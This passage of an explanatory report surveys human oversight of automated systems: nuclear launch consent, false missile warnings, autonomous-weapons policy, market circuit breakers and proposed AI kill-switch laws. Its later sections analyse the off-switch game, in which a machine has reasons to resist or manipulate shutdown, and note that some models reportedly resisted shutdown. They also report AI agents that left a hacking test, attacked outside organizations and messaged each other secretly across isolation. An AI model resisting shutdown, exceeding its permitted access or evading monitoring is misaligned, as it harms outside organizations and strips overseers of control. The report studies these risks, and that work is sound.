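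Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it and the other high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

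The article mentions automation bias, which few earlier laws did, but it only requires providers to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of it. The drivers in Volvo's experiment knew the system's limits, and more than a quarter crashed anyway. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a company could meet the design requirements without testing whether its supervisors notice when the system is wrong.

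## Human consent before weapons are used

Unlike an override, prior consent keeps a machine from acting until one or more people agree. The difference matters most when nobody does anything. A partly automated car may keep going if its driver falls asleep, but missiles stay in their silos if both officers in the missile bunker fall asleep. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so armed forces rely mainly on consent to prevent a mistaken launch.

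### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, no member of the US armed forces may have access to a nuclear weapon alone. A second qualified person must be present, and each must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground launch center must turn their keys at nearly the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the crew of a second launch center must also agree.

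The two-person rule guards against an operator launching a weapon without an order. If one officer in 10,000 would try this and officers acted independently, only one pair in 100 million would contain two such people. The real risk is higher because one officer might threaten or persuade the other.

The two-person rule doesn't protect against a mistake that both people make. If a false but convincing order arrives, both officers will probably turn their keys. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The officers who carry out the order check that it is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise.

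### The coded locks of 1962

By 1960 the United States had sent many nuclear weapons to Europe, some for use on allied aircraft and missiles. American troops were supposed to keep control of the weapons until war came. A congressional committee toured the bases that December. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went along, later recalled a lone young sentry with a rifle guarding allied planes that carried American bombs. The committee pressed for better safeguards, and engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, developed an electromechanical lock.

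President Kennedy approved the locks on June 6, 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. It did not cover weapons in the United States or at sea.

The device became known as a permissive action link. It keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which the weapon's guards do not have until a higher authority sends it. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those it guards against, and says concern about allies was the original reason for it. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes officials who worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

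During the Cuban missile crisis that October, American Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have the locks Kennedy wanted. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without permission.

Military leaders resisted the locks because a lock might keep them from using a weapon they needed. The unlocking code could arrive late, or not at all if an attack had destroyed the headquarters that held it. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Some officers also took the locks as an insult. Britain's Royal Navy thought it "invidious" to suggest that its senior officers might defy their orders. The Americans first called the device a "prohibited action link", but changed the name partly to make it more acceptable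 to the military.

This resistance may have outlasted the order to install locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, officers bypassed a safeguard because it got in the way of their job, as factory workers do.

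### Always and never

Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order and must never launch without one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite Scott Sagan's view that meeting both demands is effectively impossible.

Requiring two crews to agree makes an unauthorized launch much less likely, but it also lets either crew prevent an authorized one. If each crew independently has a 10% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling to act, a launch that needs one particular crew fails 10% of the time, and one that needs two particular crews fails 19% of the time. Industrial plants face a milder version of this trade-off when they choose how many switches must agree before a shutdown.

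Adding crews can reduce this problem. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centers, and any two can agree to launch. If each crew again has a 10% chance of being unavailable, fewer than two would be available only about once in 2,200 cases. Five crews form ten possible pairs, so the risk of an unauthorized launch is about ten times as high as with one pair, though it may still be very small. The arrangement works much less well if a single cause, such as a broken communications network or a forged order, affects every crew.

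### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, showed a Soviet missile attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at other American command centers. This seemed to confirm the attack, but the centers were all receiving the picture from NORAD's computers. Data from an exercise had entered the live warning system.

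Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the emergency command plane took off. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found no sign of any, and called off the alarm within minutes. An observer in Moscow might have mistaken the precautions for preparations to attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the incident.

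The warning of June 3, 1980, was easier to recognize as false. According to The Black Vault, a site that publishes government documents, the screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty computer chip had started replacing some zeros with twos. Bomber crews still went to their aircraft while officers checked the sensors.

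Three days later the computers again generated almost identical information, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to a memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). This time officers settled the matter without calling a conference of senior commanders. Afterward, the government moved testing off the live system and changed the test messages so they no longer looked like an attack.

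Accounts of how close the warnings came to the president are less reliable. Unredacted (2012), a blog about declassified documents, quotes Robert Gates's version, in which William Odom supposedly called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and woke him to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979 and says Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Kimball dates it to June 1980 and puts the number of missiles at 2,200. Odom's notes from the time cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it.

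Officers had good reason to doubt any warning, because a nuclear attack is far less common than a computer fault. If a warning system produces two false alarms a year and would certainly detect a real attack, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, only about one alarm in 200 is real. If a crisis raises that chance to 10%, about one alarm in 21 is real. The same warning is therefore more believable when relations are bad, which is also when a mistake is most likely to start a war.

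### How much depends on Petrov's word

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in 1983. A US intelligence advisory board later concluded that American actions that year might have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

On September 26, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for alerting the leadership. Horowitz and his coauthors write that a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system showed its highest confidence level. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected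 from clouds for missile flames.

Yury Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, also described the false alarm publicly in the 1990s, which gives the story some support besides Petrov's word. But almost everything known about what Petrov saw, thought and felt in those minutes comes from interviews he gave years later. He told reporters he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That reasoning is sensible, but people often remember their reasoning as clearer than it was, and the disagreement over Brzezinski's call shows how much such memories can change.

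Whether Petrov saved the world depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer's report could have led to a launch, because the leadership needed confirmation from other sources, including ground radars. Russia had an interest in saying so, but radar operators would have seen no missiles, which would have contradicted a false report from Petrov. He removed one serious danger, but nobody can say how likely it was to end in war.

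### Luck and safeguards

People cite these incidents both as proof that human judgment works and as proof that the world was lucky. The outcomes alone cannot show which is right. Kimball counts three more American malfunctions in the months after November 1979, so including the November alarm and Petrov's, there were at least five alarms and no launch. A safeguard that failed 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through five alarms without a failure, so the record rules out only a very poor safeguard.

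How people reached their decisions is better evidence. In the American cases, officers compared the computer's output with separate sensors and got a clear answer in time. That procedure should work again if the sensors are independent and officers have a few minutes to check them. By his own account, Petrov decided before he had such confirmation, when he thought a real attack was as likely as not. Another officer who judged the odds the same way might have relayed the warning, so luck probably played a larger part in his case.

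### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also worried about failing to retaliate. In late 1983, the United States began deploying missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes, and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s.

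Horowitz and colleagues base their description on interviews with former Soviet officers and warn that accounts differ. Someone had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then used light, radiation, earthquake and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff. If it received no order to halt within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it moved to the next step.

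Accounts of Perimeter differ mainly on this next step. In most, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In others, the system could launch those rockets by itself. Former officials have said that the designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If the officers did make the final decision, a launch still required some human consent, though not the leadership's. The officers would have known little except that the system had given them authority to launch.

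A dead-man's pedal stops a train if the driver collapses, but in the Soviet Perimeter system, losing contact with the leadership moved the weapons closer to launch. Horowitz and colleagues call this design "fail deadly".

Perimeter's makers argued that it could make a mistaken war less likely. A leader who expects to die within minutes has to decide at once whether to believe a warning, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death. The argument is reasonable, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how useful a few extra minutes can be. But leaders would have to trust the system enough to wait, and the system adds the danger that a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure during a crisis could look like a successful attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it lost much of its value as a deterrent.

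A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Horowitz and his coauthors expect countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike to accept more automation than countries that feel secure, and Perimeter fits that pattern.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the aircraft. On April 2, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

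Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final decision to fire in both cases. Army investigators blamed automation bias and found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The operators also had very little time. A crew that waits for more evidence may die if the missile is real, so an operator who must decide within a minute has a strong reason to go along with the computer.

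The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even a computer that rarely misclassified aircraft would therefore have had many chances to do so. The Army has since trained operators on similar situations.

Faster targeting could make largely formal consent more common. The Straits Times warns that systems that leave the final decision to people can still greatly increase the number of targets and shorten the time for each. An officer who approves 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each one. With 1,000 targets, she has 29 seconds and can do little more than check that nothing looks obviously wrong, though she still formally consents to each one.

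### American policy on autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. People still consent, but they do so in advance and to a type of target rather than a particular one. Some military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision to fire.

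American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, a phrase that can be interpreted in many ways. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive and told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

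The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine that April. The document is not public, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on it. The doctrine describes current systems, in which a person starts each action, and future systems, in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, and it acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present. But moving people from approving actions to monitoring them would give them the job they do worst, as the experiments on pilots and drivers show.

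In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported.

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. It was the first time the two countries had said this together, but the statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could rely on an AI system to judge whether an attack is under way and still be in control in the same sense that the Patriot crews were.

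### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its members agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument. A group of experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

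The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted immediate negotiations on a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its practical argument is that commanders have to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive harm, which is difficult if they cannot predict what a weapon will do. Better sensors could weaken this argument. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, gives the moral argument in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies and that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

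The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, and Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda. Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons. The United States has also argued in earlier talks that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. That claim is hard to test because armies publish little about how their weapons choose targets. Human control doesn't guarantee restraint. KPBS cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and people still controlled those weapons remotely.

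The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October, 163 states had voted at the United Nations to call for negotiations on an instrument. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported binding rules. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

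### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, are in a dispute over whether a supplier may also withhold consent to how its technology is used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use Claude for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. In March 2026 he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts.

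Anthropic argues that current AI is too unreliable to use safely in autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, not particular operations. Anthropic also claims that the government punished it for stating its views.

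The government replies that a private company should not be able to limit what the military does. It also fears that restrictions built into a model could disable a system during an operation. That fear belongs to the "always" half of the old dilemma, while Anthropic's worry about unreliable weapons belongs to the "never" half.

Courts have reached different results on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as "illegal and baseless", The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed, though it did not question the company's good intentions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says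 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The government's concern about hidden restrictions has some merit, because a commander needs to know in advance when a tool will not work. But the concern is a better reason to choose another supplier than to apply a label meant for foreign sabotage. Lin similarly wrote in an earlier ruling, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Stopping would have taken time, because the military had built Claude deeply into its systems and was using it in the bombing campaign in Iran.

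Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

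## Halting software, from automated trading to AI

A trading program can send hundreds of orders within seconds, so nobody can approve each one in advance. Exchanges and brokers instead program limits that block certain trades, and they can halt trading when something goes wrong. American stock markets have had such halts since 1988, so there is a long record of how they work, but there is hardly any record yet for halts of AI systems.

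### How circuit breakers work

A market circuit breaker suspends trading when prices move too far or too fast. American exchanges adopted the first ones after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 23% in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day.

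Other breakers apply to individual companies' shares. For most large companies, trades must take place within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, the share can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

A circuit breaker gives buyers time to find out whether there is bad news and to place orders if there isn't, but it does not fix whatever made prices fall. People who need to sell, though, cannot do so during a halt. Halts are easy to enforce because every order has to pass through an exchange's or a broker's computers.

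### The five-second pause of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500. According to a joint report American regulators published that September, the program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

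The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted trading in them for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a cascade of automatic sales. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, even though the selling program kept running for several more minutes.

This timing makes the pause a plausible cause of the recovery. But low prices also attract buyers, who might have come back anyway, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by giving other programs time to place orders.

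The pause covered only the futures contracts. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some traded for a penny. The market-wide breaker did not trigger, because it then required the Dow to fall at least 10% and the Dow fell about 9%. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced the single-share breakers over the next three years.

The new circuit breakers sometimes halted trading too often. On August 24, 2015, they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts affected funds whose prices should follow the shares they own. With so many prices frozen, traders found it harder to tell what the funds were worth.

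### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Brokers can also check their own orders before sending them. A pre-trade limit rejects an order that is too large, duplicates another, is far from the market price, or would take the firm's total exposure past a cap. In November 2010, American regulators adopted a rule requiring such checks. Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, still lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012.

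According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software for routing orders, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new software started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, because Knight had moved the code that kept count. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades.

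Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the system kept running. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running the old function too.

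Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Growing at their average rate, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million within the first second. A limit that low might block legitimate orders on a busy morning, but even an enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the system in about 80 seconds, after a loss of roughly $14 million.

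Stopping the orders did not undo the trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, but this does not reverse completed trades either.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker can change how investors behave before it triggers. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and trading will halt at 7%. An investor who has to sell today may sell at once to avoid being locked in, and if enough investors do this, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

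China's market-wide circuit breaker, the best-known example, came into force at the start of 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the first limit in the early afternoon and the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening, including the halt. Regulators suspended the breaker that night.

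The limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the American system, so investors had good reason to expect a second halt soon after the first. But they also had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Removing the breaker did not end the steep falls. The index rose about 2% on the first day without it, then fell about 5% on the next trading day.

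Circuit breakers have a mixed record in the United States. On October 27, 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. Within half an hour of reopening, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market early. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% breaker halted trading on four days, and the market never reached the 13% limit. The wider gap between the two limits may have helped, but four days are too few to show that it did.

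Experiments and studies of single shares give better evidence. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) found that volunteers in laboratory markets traded earlier when a fall in prices could close the market. But prices were no further from the shares' true value than in markets without a breaker. In Taiwan, where a share could then move at most 7% in a day, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. An approaching halt therefore probably makes some people trade sooner, but there is much less evidence that it makes crashes worse.

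### Turing and Wiener on switching machines off

In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought people would still feel humbled by the machines.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in 1960 that because people act slowly, a machine may do harm before anyone can respond, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. He warned that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want. Knight's staff later had the same problem of responding too slowly, with a program far simpler than the machines Wiener had in mind.

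### The off-switch game

Knight's program had no goal that would give it a reason to resist being stopped, but a more capable machine might. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine is designed to do what is valuable to a person but is uncertain how valuable a particular action would be. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

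The action's value to the person is *U*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Acting immediately is worth the average of *U* over everything the machine considers possible, and switching off is worth zero. A person who knows *U* will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. This average is never lower than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is higher than both if the machine thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

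Suppose the action has a 0.8 probability of gaining 10 and a 0.2 probability of losing 20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, on average. If the machine defers to a person who never makes a mistake, it keeps the gains and avoids the losses, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8.

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The person allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

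8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. A machine designed only to get the best result should defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time, because deferring is then worth 6.8, but not to someone who is wrong half the time, when it is worth only 2. For example, a driverless car should not necessarily stop because a toddler has pressed a button.

### Objections to the game

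The more confident a machine is that its action is good, the less reason it has to defer to a person. If the probability that the action is good is 0.98 instead of 0.8, the machine should defer only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time. A machine that learns what people want may therefore become less likely to let them stop it. This is harmless if the machine has learned correctly, but people want an off switch mainly in case it has not.

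Ryan Carey (2018) showed how a programming mistake can lead a machine to ignore an order to shut down. If its designers leave people's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, the machine can become confident in a wrong answer and conclude that it has nothing to learn from the order. Carey argued that obedience to such orders should depend on a small part of the system that engineers can check, rather than on everything the machine believes about human values.

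The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues (2024) studied a version in which the machine has information the person lacks, and found that the machine may do better by avoiding shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questioned whether a machine would always value what it could learn from people.

Soares and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a machine rewarded for shutting down may try to get people to press the switch if the reward is greater than the one for its task, and may try to stop them if it is smaller. Setting the two rewards exactly equal removes both incentives, but it also leaves the machine with no reason to keep the switch working.

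Waiting for an answer can also lower the payoff. In the example above, if the delay lowers it by 1, deferring is worthwhile only if the person errs less than a quarter of the time. In markets, a delay of a few seconds may cost more than the trade is worth.

The game describes a machine programmed to calculate the value of deferring, and today's AI models may not work that way because they learn their behavior from training. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that some models have already tried to resist being shut down. The game still shows that a reliable off switch depends partly on what the machine is trying to achieve and how sure it is.

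### How late the halts came in 2026

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running code or visiting websites. In 2026, several companies' agents broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's incidents show how long it can take for anyone to realize that an agent needs to be stopped.

In May, more than 2,000 malicious software packages appeared on RubyGems, a public code library. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Two months later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages for several days without anyone noticing.

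The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* says that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

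Arab 48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that critics of kill switches argue some attacks took months to detect and were largely over by then. A faster switch would have done little to stop harm that nobody had noticed. But agents that have attacked one organization may attack another, so a late halt can still be worthwhile.

Gulf News reports that OpenAI now says it should pause any activity that sets off one of its most serious monitoring alerts, unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If nobody acts, the activity is supposed to stop, as a train does when its driver ignores the vigilance buzzer. The rule cannot help if no alert goes off. Half an hour is also a long time for software, and Knight Capital would have lost about $300 million in that time.

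### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply to a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices, if the company sells or otherwise provides access to the system and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

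These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities.

After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to act, but the government would not get a kill switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

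The bill lists four kinds of incident. One is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others are interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and "loss of control", which includes pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

This exception could matter a great deal. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says in its press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test of the agents' hacking skills. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that an order was unlawful. Congress could easily remove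 the doubt by stating that the exception ends once the system being tested affects outsiders.

The bill also lets the secretary give an order only after deciding that an incident has occurred. This protects companies from orders based on vague fears, but a system that has clearly become dangerous without yet doing anything on the list could keep running unless its developer chose to stop it. The government may have other powers in such cases. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The office called this an awkward solution.

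Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the case against the bill and reports concerns that it was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. This criticism seems unfair, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a stronger objection in the same article. He expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. Supporters answer that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. Neither side has much evidence, because the law would be the first of its kind.

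### California, Britain and the White House

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a group of experts to draft guidance on AI safety and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, The Indian Express (2026) reports. Gulf News adds that their recommendations are to cover independent checks of whether emergency shutoffs work. The order does not require any company to install a shutoff. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a state bill that included a shutdown requirement, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

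In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create an emergency shutdown power. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a similar amendment. Sobel's text, as given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that the centers use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

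The government rejected the idea on September 11. In a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. That is true, but the amendments had the narrower purpose of letting ministers stop a dangerous system running in Britain. They would not have helped against an agent attacking a British hospital from an American data center, which may be the more likely case, since American companies develop most of the leading models.

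Arab 48 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks kill switches are better than nothing but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

By October, the British government was more worried about speed. It said that serious incidents involving agents could unfold faster than existing emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. On October 19 it proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the amendment is too weak because companies would report near misses only voluntarily. He describes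 one at his own company, whose agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems without causing an incident. Miller's company has an interest in stricter monitoring, but near misses do provide useful warnings, as the 1988 letter about the Waterfall train's pedal did.

The Trump administration opposes measures that would slow AI development because it fears that China would take the lead. President Trump has also dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, Arab 48 reports. The Indian Express described the federal bill as stalled in September. The fear of losing to China is a stronger argument against a general slowdown than against a kill switch, since a kill switch does not slow a company down until it is used. However, companies would have to spend money on the controls, and a badly timed shutdown order could put one of them behind its rivals.

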